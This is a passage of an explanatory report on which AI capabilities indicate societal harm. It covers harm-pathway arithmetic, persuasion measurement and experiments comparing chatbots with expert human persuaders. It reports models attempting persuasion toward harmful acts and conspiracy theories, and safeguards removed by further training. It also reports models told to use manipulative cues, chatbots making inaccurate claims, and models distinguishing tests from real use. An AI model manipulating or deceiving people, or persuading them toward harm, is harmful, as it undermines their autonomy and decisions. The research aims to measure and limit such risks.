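# Which AI capabilities indicate potential societal harm: persuasion, general capability and other measures

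## How a capability is turned into an estimate of harm

AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers test AI systems for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping someone make a weapon, breaking into computer networks or changing how people vote. These tests measure what a system can do. The amount of harm also depends on who uses the system, for what, how often and against which defences. Anyone who calls a system dangerous to society because of a high score is therefore making assumptions about those factors too.

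Societal harm here means damage large enough to matter to a whole country or more. It covers mass casualties, large economic losses, damage to elections and public institutions, and loss of control over AI systems, meaning that people can no longer direct them or shut them down. Smaller harms such as scams might also count if there were ten million of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks by cause. It lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and the manipulation of public opinion under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and disruption of the labour market under systemic risks.

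Waiting for these harms to occur and then measuring them would be irresponsible, but acting early also has risks. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Records of past incidents are of limited help. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent incidents that got public attention. The databases also can't include events that have never happened before. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many potential harms have not even been meaningfully imagined, and proposes that analysts write out plausible catastrophes and then estimate their losses and probabilities.

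### The vocabulary, on one example

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a criminal who uses an AI model to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient. If an employee of an arms manufacturer falls for one, the criminal could get into the company's files and sell them to a foreign state, which could copy a weapon and use it to kill people. This is one harm pathway, or route from a system's use to damage. The paper divides such a pathway into development, diffusion, use, initial harm (the break-in) and impact (the deaths).

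A capability is something a system can do when someone sets it up and instructs it to do its best, such as write an email that fools a trained employee. General capability is the common level of performance across many different tasks. The textbook chapter *Intelligence* recommends using the term "capabilities" instead of "intelligence" when discussing risk. People disagree about what intelligence is, and a system that can do a dangerous thing is dangerous however it acquired the ability.

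Propensity is how readily a system does something it could decline to do. Two models may write equally good phishing emails, but one may refuse nine in ten requests for them while the other refuses none. Reach is how many people or computer systems an AI system comes into contact with, such as the staff of one firm or of ten thousand. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with the AI system than with the tools available without it. If a criminal's own emails get him into 3 firms in 100 and the model's emails get him into 5, the uplift is two percentage points.

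Phishing is also a form of manipulation, which means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Persuasion is a broader term for changing what people believe, want or do by communicating with them.

An indicator is a measurable quantity used in place of one that can't be measured directly, in this case potential harm. For example, the share of practice hacking tasks that a model solves is an indicator of the damage it could help criminals do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) considers four kinds of evidence that could serve as indicators: benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a score), red-teaming (experts trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a system), uplift studies and reports of real incidents. It uses benchmarks, mostly because they are cheap and anyone can rerun them on the next model.

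A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. For instance, a company might decide that once a model can break into well-defended networks unaided, only vetted customers may use it. AI thresholds mostly use capability as a proxy for risk, without stating how likely or severe the harm would be. By contrast, Ziosi and colleagues recount that the US aviation authority limits the risk itself, requiring that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also objects to leaving likelihood and severity unstated. It quotes company rules that ask for a causal pathway to severe harm, and calls for an explicit probability and size of harm for each pathway.

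### A model of one pathway

A rough estimate for a single pathway needs four numbers:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success × share not stopped or undone

Expected harm is the average harm per year if the same year could be repeated many times. The first three factors follow Murray and colleagues, who multiply how often a chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end, and the damage if it does. For deliberate misuse, they also split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. The last factor covers what happens after an attempt succeeds, as when engineers restore a network from backups or a voter hears the other side a week later. Bernardi's group calls such measures remedies. A spam filter that blocks the phishing email is already counted under chance of success, and counting it again in the last factor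 would make the estimate too low.

Here are two pathways with invented numbers, in an invented common unit of harm.

| | Persuasive conversations | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% |
| Harm per success | 1 unit | 10,000 units |
| Share not stopped or undone | 10% | 50% |
| Expected harm | 5,000 units | 5,000 units |

Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total, but some can increase more than others. Only a tenth of the persuasive effect lasts, so if all of it lasted, the harm would rise tenfold, to 50,000 units. Half of the attack damage already gets through, so if all of it did, the total would only double.

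Two risks with the same expected total harm can also differ in how much their harm varies from year to year. If each attempt is independent, a million conversations a year with a 5% success rate produce close to 50,000 successes every year, while ten attacks a year with a 10% success rate produce none in about 35% of years and two or more in about 26%. A year without a successful attack can therefore occur even when the risk hasn't changed.

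Uplift is the difference between the formula's results with and without AI. If the attackers would have succeeded 8% of the time without AI, the baseline is 4,000 units, and AI adds the other 1,000 of the 5,000. In the persuasion case, if human campaigners could have held 100,000 of the conversations just as effectively, the baseline is 500 units, and AI adds the other 4,500 even though it is no more persuasive than a person.

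The chance of success often hides a chain of steps. If all *n* steps must succeed, then

P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones worked. Five steps at 63% each give roughly the 10% in the table. An AI system that makes one of those steps certain raises the total to 16%, and a system that lifts all five to 80% raises it to 33%. But take an attack with four easy steps at 95% and one hard step at 12%. The total is again about 10%, and perfect help with the hard step alone brings it to 81%. The same test result can therefore mean very little or a great deal, depending on whether the tested skill is the bottleneck.

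### Which factors a capability test can inform

A capability test is most directly relevant to the chance of success. It is also somewhat relevant to the number of attempts, since a system that does an attacker's work quickly lets him try more often, and to the harm per success, since better tools may let him attack larger targets. Testing the AI system alone will not reveal how many people want to attack. It also will not reveal the share not stopped or undone, which depends mostly on defenders and institutions.

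Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the factors for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For one of these, a ransomware attack on small firms, they recruited nine security experts. The experts assumed that a given benchmark task was the hardest a model could solve, then estimated how many attackers there would be, how often each would try, how likely each step was to work and how much damage would follow. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five experts.

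In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of autumn 2025 than without AI. Changes in the number of attackers, the number of attempts, success rates and damage all contributed to the increase across the scenarios. These estimates are informed opinion, much of it simulated, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark task got harder. Part of this difference arises because a probability cannot exceed 1. Still, a forecast based only on success rates would miss much of what these experts expected to change.

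The study also did not measure persuasion directly. The researchers had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so they extrapolated from hacking and software-flaw exercises.

The formula has limits. Its factors may affect each other. If the attackers' success rate doubles and the better odds attract twice as many attempts, the attack total rises to 20,000 units, not 10,000. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out this link. They also expect their method to understate risk when a few rare events cause most of the harm, and they don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. They measure harm from cyberattacks in US dollars, but no comparable unit exists for a weakened election. Assigning 1 unit to a changed mind and 10,000 to an attack therefore settles much of the comparison by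 judgement.

### Four questions for any indicator

Few people will run the full calculation for every pathway, so in practice they have to rely on a handful of indicators. They should ask the same four questions about each one: does it track harm, for which pathways, does it give warning in time, and can anyone measure it soundly?

An indicator tracks harm if harm tends to rise when the indicator rises. Psychological testing calls this criterion validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the concept to AI, where it means that a score correlates with some outside standard and, in particular, that it predicts performance in the real world. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from automated driving. Even if a company accurately counts its crashes and disengagements (moments when the automated system hands over or a human takes over), a lower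 count than a rival's does not show that its cars are safer unless someone has established how those events relate to safety. The company may have driven on easier roads. The problem is worse for catastrophes, because there are hardly any outcomes to correlate a score with. Ziosi and colleagues list the link between test results and real-world harm as an open problem, so the case for an indicator often has to rest on an explanation of how the capability would cause harm.

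An indicator can track one kind of harm well and be irrelevant to another. For example, a hacking score may help estimate harm from ransomware but not harm to elections. Even within a single pathway to harm, testers may cover only the part that is easy to score, which *Measurement Without Validity* treats as a failure of content validity. Murray and colleagues address this by matching benchmark tasks to individual steps of an attack, though they acknowledge that the match is often imperfect.

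Incident counts rise only after the damage has begun. Benchmark scores can rise earlier, but a benchmark no longer separates the best systems once they score near the maximum, so Murray and colleagues accept only benchmarks that leave room for improvement. Scores can rise quickly. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues report that a leading model scored 12.5% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, in May 2024, and that a leading model scored 55% in autumn 2025.

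Estimating harm from a capability first requires inferring the capability from a test score. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. Users care whether a system can do mathematics, and a benchmark score shows this only if the system has not, for example, already seen the problems in training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scores studies on whether they distinguish the behaviour they target from similar ones, such as strategic deception from sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Tests can also underestimate a capability. Testers may give a system fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for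 models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The proposed measures correspond to different parts of the formula. Persuasive ability is the chance of success in a conversation. General capability may raise the chance of success on many pathways at once. Tests of specific dangerous tasks, such as those in hacking or biology, cover particular steps of particular pathways. Propensity, which includes both starting harmful attempts and agreeing to help with them, affects the number of attempts. Reach affects how many targets those attempts touch. Recorded harm reflects all four factors, so it is the most direct of these measures, but it is available only after the harm has occurred.

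## What persuasive ability is and how it is measured

Persuasive ability covers honest and dishonest ways of changing people's minds. A doctor who explains a real test result uses it, and so does a swindler who invents one. Most people would object only to the swindler, so researchers divide influence by the means it uses. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report experiments by Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, and start from these distinctions:

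- Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, with open goals, and leaves people free to weigh them.
- Manipulation gets round people's ability to reason or weakens it, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.
- Deception is the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.
- Coercion restricts people's options, as when an employer threatens to fire anyone who votes the wrong way.

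Real cases don't always fit. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, writes that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of manipulation.

Suppose a chatbot gives a voter many true facts, all of which favour one candidate. A lawyer in court does much the same thing, but everyone knows which side she is on. A voter who takes the chatbot for a neutral adviser can't allow for what it leaves out. Akbulut and colleagues require open goals for rational persuasion, so the same text could be rational persuasion from a declared campaigner and close to manipulation from a supposedly neutral source, and checking the facts would not reveal the difference.

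*Interpersonal Manipulation* sets out the philosopher Robert Noggle's account, on which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the manipulator's own ideals for them. Suppose a man sincerely believes that a useless herb cures cancer and gives a sick friend the best evidence he has. He is neither manipulating nor deceiving his friend, because he is living up to his ideals, but the friend may still die.

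Flattery is harder to classify as manipulation. If a shop assistant's praise makes a customer feel obliged to buy a coat, it bypasses his judgement, but an honest remark that the colour suits him gives him a reason to buy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* similarly says that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if she was about to do something seriously immoral. Akbulut and colleagues look for eight manipulative cues in a model's text, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. Flattery is not one of them, so a model that sold things by flattery alone would score zero.

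Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always harms a person's autonomy to some degree, even when it fails. But harm to a society depends at least as much on the result of persuasion as on the method, and honest argument for a bad policy can also have bad results. Most of the tests below therefore measure persuasion of every kind, and only some also check for manipulation.

### Asking people how persuasive a text seems

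The simplest way to measure persuasive ability is to show people a text and ask them to rate how persuasive it is. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it classed its o1 model as a medium risk for political persuasion. They cite earlier research in which the perceived effectiveness of messages rarely correlated with their actual effectiveness. Ratings could therefore make a model look much more or much less dangerous than it is.

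The gap has some plausible explanations. A rater who already agrees with an argument can give it top marks without changing his mind. An undecided reader may find a plain paragraph dull and still be persuaded by it. Raters may also be guessing how a text would affect other people, whose doubts they don't share.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, seems to have avoided this mistake in a 2024 study. As Chen and colleagues describe it, participants stated their support for a claim, read an argument by a person or a model, and then stated their support again. Chen and colleagues find the study's design unclear, however, and note that the people who read human arguments were much more likely to be duplicate participants. Anthropic also compared human and AI arguments across claims rather than within each claim. If the human arguments happened to address claims on which opinions are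 harder to shift, the models would look more persuasive than they are.

### Measuring attitudes before and after

A sounder design measures people's attitudes twice and compares them with a control group. Imagine that 1,000 people rate their agreement with lowering the voting age, from 0 to 100. Half of them then talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and the other half watch a video about gardening. These averages are invented:

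| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot group | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Control group | 42 | 45 | +3 |

attitude shift = (52 − 40) − (45 − 42) = 12 − 3 = 9 points

Without the control group, the researchers would attribute all 12 points to the chatbot. But 3 of those points have another cause, such as the day's news or people thinking harder about the question the second time. If the researchers compared only the final scores, they would get 7 points, because the chatbot group happened to start 2 points lower. Random assignment makes such starting gaps small in large groups.

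The same average can also come from very different outcomes. An average shift of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by about 9 points, or that a tenth of the group moved by 90 points and the rest didn't move. The second outcome would probably matter more in a close election.

The choice of control group determines what the result means. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 people to watch an unrelated video, watch a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for a pro-immigration policy, or have one of two chatbot conversations about the same policy. One chatbot claimed to be human, and the other said it was an AI. Comparing the chatbots with the unrelated video measures their total effect. Comparing them with the teacher's video measures something closer to uplift, since a campaign could already have used that video. When the researchers surveyed participants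 again five weeks later, a little over half of the chatbots' effect remained.

Even this design relies on survey answers. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find, and changing an answer has no consequences for them.

### Putting money at stake

Google DeepMind has tried to address this by asking participants to act on their views. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK. A chatbot whose instructions included manipulative techniques it could use tried to talk 421 of them into a position. The other 189 read flashcards arguing for or against a stance. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause.

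Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the flashcards on most measures. Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models and judged the newer one well short of its threshold for concern. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) argue that the study was too small to be very reassuring. On one measure, the odds that people switched sides were more than twice as high with the newer model, but the margins of error were very wide. They think the newer model probably is more persuasive. That is a reasonable best guess, but the data are too noisy to provide much evidence either way.

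The 2026 experiments by Akbulut and colleagues were much larger, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India across nine studies. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. About a third read one-sided cards. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal and told not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. For the remaining third, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues.

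Afterwards, participants could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, invest extra money in their chosen strategy or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. They believed that real money was at stake, but the organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, so nobody lost savings or took a harmful pill. The researchers explained at the end that these had been made up.

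The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome with the model to the odds with the cards. Among people whose initial fund choice opposed the manipulative model's goal, 327 switched and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 means the outcome was equally likely with the model and with the cards.

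| Odds ratio against the cards | Policy | Finance | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched sides: manipulative model | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Switched sides: model with only a goal | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Committed money: manipulative model | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Committed money: model with only a goal | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

For money, only the finance results are clearly above 1. In finance, the manipulative model got 65% of its opponents to switch funds, against 35% for the cards, but it raised the share of all participants who invested only from 52% to 62%. The change in opinions alone would therefore overstate the change in behaviour.

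The researchers conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this depends partly on the cards it was compared with. They also counted people who already leaned the model's way and then moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement. With the manipulative model, 59% of such people moved this far in health and 49% in finance. With the cards alone, 58% did in health, where the cards looked like customer reviews, and 17% did in finance. The model's odds ratio relative to the cards was therefore only 1.04 in health, compared with 4.76 in finance.

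Telling the model to manipulate people made manipulative cues more common in its replies, but it was often about as successful as when it only had a goal. In the policy discussions, the cues appeared in 30.3% of replies with the instruction and 8.8% without it. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, but this correlation doesn't show that the appeals backfired. The counts are also uncertain, because the language model that made them was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

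Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Google DeepMind's summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

### Replacing the audience with a model

Studies of this size are slow and expensive, so some developers use a second AI model in place of a human audience. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, for instance, one model tries to get another to donate money. Such tests cost little, can be run on every new version and put no human participants at risk. But *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) points out that they assume language models respond to persuasion as people do, which many researchers dispute.

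Using simulated participants in place of people can distort what the persuader does as well as how the listener reacts. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate simulated participants, 64.5% of its replies contained manipulative cues, about twice the share in conversations with people. They think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. However, they could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no person was involved, which may explain part of the difference.

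### Measuring attempts instead of success

Researchers can't ethically test whether a model can persuade real people to do seriously harmful things, such as joining a terrorist group. Kowal and colleagues therefore measure whether a model attempts persuasion on such topics. Their benchmark, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, counts as an attempt any content that appears aimed at changing or reinforcing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions.

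*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) gives other reasons for ignoring whether an attempt succeeds. It argues that an attempt that seems to fail can still create doubt, or might work on people more vulnerable than those in a test. When the topic is a serious crime, even a very low success rate could do a lot of damage.

The benchmark has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions such as a preference for cake over pie, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as kidnapping for ransom. The researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of a statement. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, and they exchange messages for three rounds. GPT-4o also judges whether each of the model's messages is an attempt to persuade, and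 a smaller model identifies refusals.

The researchers tested twelve models this way in 2025. All of them argued for every harmless fact and opinion, and most also argued for conspiracy theories. On the plainly harmful acts, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet almost always refused, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in around 30% of cases, and GPT-4o did so on 59 of 100 topics. But GPT-4o refused every time when the researchers asked it to help with the same 100 acts directly. After they used further training to bypass its safeguards, it refused almost nothing.

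The finding holds up fairly well despite the apparent risk of using GPT-4o as persuader, listener and judge at once. With other models as judge or listener, GPT-4o's attempt rate on the harmful topics stayed between 56% and 74%. Three of the researchers also labelled a sample of messages by hand, and their majority verdict matched the automated judge 84% of the time. The judge was much worse at grading how hard a model was trying, and did little better than chance on a 100-step scale, so the benchmark only records whether an attempt took place.

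The benchmark measures propensity, which provides little evidence of persuasive ability, because a model that complies might convince nobody and safeguards might stop an extremely persuasive model from trying. It also tests obedience to an explicit instruction, which Kowal and colleagues acknowledge is a different problem from a model quietly building a user's trust in pursuit of its own goal.

Models' willingness to attempt harmful persuasion can also change quickly. When Kowal and colleagues reran the benchmark for their 2026 study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts on the plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro made them about 90% of the time, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing two sentences from the instructions, including one telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, still left a rate of 75%. The rate fell to about 25% when Gemini 3 Pro was set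 to do a high level of reasoning before answering. A test of one version at one setting may therefore be a poor guide to the next release, or even to the same model at a different setting.

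## How persuasive current models are

The best evidence on how persuasive models are comes from experiments in which AI systems and people try to persuade the same kind of audience.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that early AI systems could not match professional debaters. Chatbots have since become much more persuasive. Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and in 2026 that chatbots could also talk people into such beliefs. Experiments with GPT-4 by Salvi and colleagues (2025) suggested that AI might already persuade about as well as an ordinary member of the public. An ordinary person is a fairly low standard, though, because campaigns, lobbying firms and charities can hire professional persuaders.

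Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether AI can persuade better than those people. They registered a plan for each experiment in advance. The audience was 6,923 people, who held 18,978 conversations. Three experiments measured opinions and one measured donations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

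### AI against four kinds of human persuader

In the opinion experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100. The positions included raising the UK's state pension age, admitting more immigrants and keeping the monarchy. The participant then chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

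The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers instructed them to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in an earlier experiment. The human persuaders came from four groups:

- The random laypeople were 132 ordinary users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The best tenth earned a £10 bonus.
- The tournament winners were 87 Prolific users who had come out on top in a four-round knockout with 1,154 entrants.
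- The professional canvassers were 19 fundraisers from a UK firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the policy positions a week in advance.
- The elite debaters were 56 people who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of them were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, by vote, and did about eight hours of paid research.

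Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation that was larger the more effective they were compared with the AI.

| Human persuaders | Attitude shift against control | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
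| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The leads in the table compare each group with the AI's average of 12.9 points across all three opinion experiments. In the debaters' experiment, the AI did better than this average and led the debaters by 6.0 points. This larger lead is probably the fairer comparison, because the AI and the debaters were working at the same time with the same pool of people.

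Talent, practice and money clearly helped the humans. The tournament winners were 50% more persuasive than the random laypeople, although both groups came from the same website. Long experience in fundraising seems to have helped less, since the canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners. Perhaps much of what canvassers learn on the job doesn't help in a typed argument about pensions.

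Group averages can hide a few unusually persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each person in the laypeople, tournament and debater groups. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. This comparison is not conclusive, because the random laypeople held only about eight conversations each, which makes their individual scores noisy, and the statistical method adjusts for noise by pulling every score towards the average of that person's group. When the researchers removed this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were far enough above the AI's to look like real differences, but about 16 would have looked that way by chance even if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI. A few people may be more persuasive than these models, but the data contain no evidence of them.

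The AI led on all ten policy positions, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who started out fairly opposed (8.7 points) than among those who started out fairly favourable (3.7 points), probably partly because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale.

The rules of the contest put the humans at some disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaigner with a file of prepared answers would be faster. The human persuaders were also strangers to their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust, and much everyday persuasion comes from friends, relatives and doctors.

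### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

People who lose to a machine can sometimes learn from it, as board game players have. To test whether this would work for persuasion, the researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. This was the first feedback they had received on how persuasive they were.

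The debaters' messages became 19% longer, with 54% more checkable claims. Their average effect rose by about 1 point to 9.7 points, the highest of any human group. But the increase was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

Training may still help people. The data are compatible with an improvement of up to 2.5 points, and eight hours is not much time to change habits that the debaters had built up over an average of nine years of competition. But even a 2.5-point improvement would have left them behind.

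Making the AI reply more slowly and briefly reduced its advantage over human debaters much more than coaching the humans did. In the original contest, the humans' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI to the coaching experiment that waited about 92 seconds before replying and wrote about 51 words per message.

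Getting the length right took some arithmetic, because the models didn't reliably obey an instruction to write 51 words. The researchers reset the requested length every day with this formula:

next target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *p* is the share of the conversations already collected, and *M* is the model's average length so far. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first half of the conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring its final average back to 51.

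The estimated difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. The full-speed AI beat the slowed version by 4.2 points.

The AI was more persuasive than the expert debaters, but it wrote more than five times as many words per message and had a little over one and a half times the effect. There is no evidence that it argues better sentence by sentence, or that it uses psychological techniques that champion debaters don't know. Its persuasive power is also limited. A shift of 12.9 points would move a person from 40 to about 53 on the scale, from mild disagreement to roughly neutral.

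The tie is not very reassuring, because a system that equals coached international debaters while writing at their pace is already very persuasive, and nobody who uses AI to persuade people has any reason to slow it down. The tie is more useful for predicting where the AI's advantage would carry over. Someone who received six of the AI's full-length messages would have read about 1,800 words. The participants were earning around £12 an hour, so they had a reason to keep reading, whereas a voter who gets an unwanted message on her phone can just close it. On a phone call, both sides could talk only about as fast as a listener can follow, so much of the AI's advantage might disappear. Tone of voice and rapport could also favour either side. These experiments used only text, so they can't show how persuasive the AI would be on a call.

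### Counting claims, and whether they have to be true

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed and length help the AI persuade because they let it fit more information into a conversation. They tested this with an automated system that picked out every checkable claim in the persuaders' messages and looked it up on the web. The full-speed AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed AI.

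The human groups and AI models that made more claims were more persuasive on average. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their average persuasive effects. Each doubling of the number of claims was associated with about the same gain, whether from 3 to 6 or from 15 to 30. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

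The participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the researchers slowed down the AI, its ratings for strength of argument and for how much people learned each fell by almost 12 points. Its ratings for being enjoyable to talk to and for making people feel understood fell by only about half as much, and people found it more human-like.

The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coached debaters made 54% more claims, an increase of about 1.6, so they must have gone from roughly 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and still only tied with them. If claims were all that mattered, a straight line between the results for the uncoached debaters and the full-speed AI would put the slowed AI at around 11 points, but it got about 10. Slowing down the AI changed not only the number of claims but also the length of its messages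 and the wait between them. Long, instant replies may impress people for other reasons, such as making the AI seem expert.

The accuracy of the claims made little difference to how persuasive they were. On average, some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less so. This is worrying because it suggests that false arguments may not fail by themselves. When a conversation contains dozens of claims, hardly anyone will stop to look them up.

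Experiments around three national elections found a similar pattern. David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and stick to facts. The conversations lasted about six minutes (Petrova, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, 2025).

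According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. The website adds that the 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of adverts that researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The team that tested the chatbots also ran experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' elections in 2025, and Nature Asia reports similar effects in both countries.

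The American shifts are much smaller than the 12.9 points for policy positions. Most Americans already had firm views about Trump and Harris, whereas few Britons have thought hard about returning museum objects to other countries, one of the ten policy positions. The American conversations were also less than half as long and used older models. The experiments don't show how much each of these differences contributed. A shift of 3.9 points doesn't mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote.

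In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stay factual. Discussing policy and evidence was more persuasive than discussing the candidates' personalities. Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A plausible explanation for the inaccurate claims is that a model that has to keep arguing for one side eventually runs out of accurate claims and starts making inaccurate ones.

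In a quiz experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was more persuasive than human persuaders, both when arguing for right answers and when arguing for wrong ones. Some participants answered the questions alone. Others answered while either Claude or a person who could earn money by succeeding tried to talk them into a right or wrong answer. People who worked alone got 70% of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82% with Claude and 78% with a human. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55% with Claude and 62% with a human.

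The AI's advantage in the quiz was less secure than these averages suggest. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, it clearly beat the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. Claude's lead began at about 13 points and fell by about 1 point with each of the ten questions, mostly because of the questions on which it argued for a wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected a false argument from Claude, they went along with Claude 61% of the time, down from 73%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. People seem to learn that an AI is unreliable only after they notice at least one of its falsehoods, which is much easier in a quiz with definite answers than in a debate about immigration.

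### What people do when they know it is an AI

Participants in the contest with the debaters did not know whether they were talking to a machine. If labeling the AI made people more suspicious, the results would overstate how persuasive a labeled AI would be. But a label may instead make people less suspicious.

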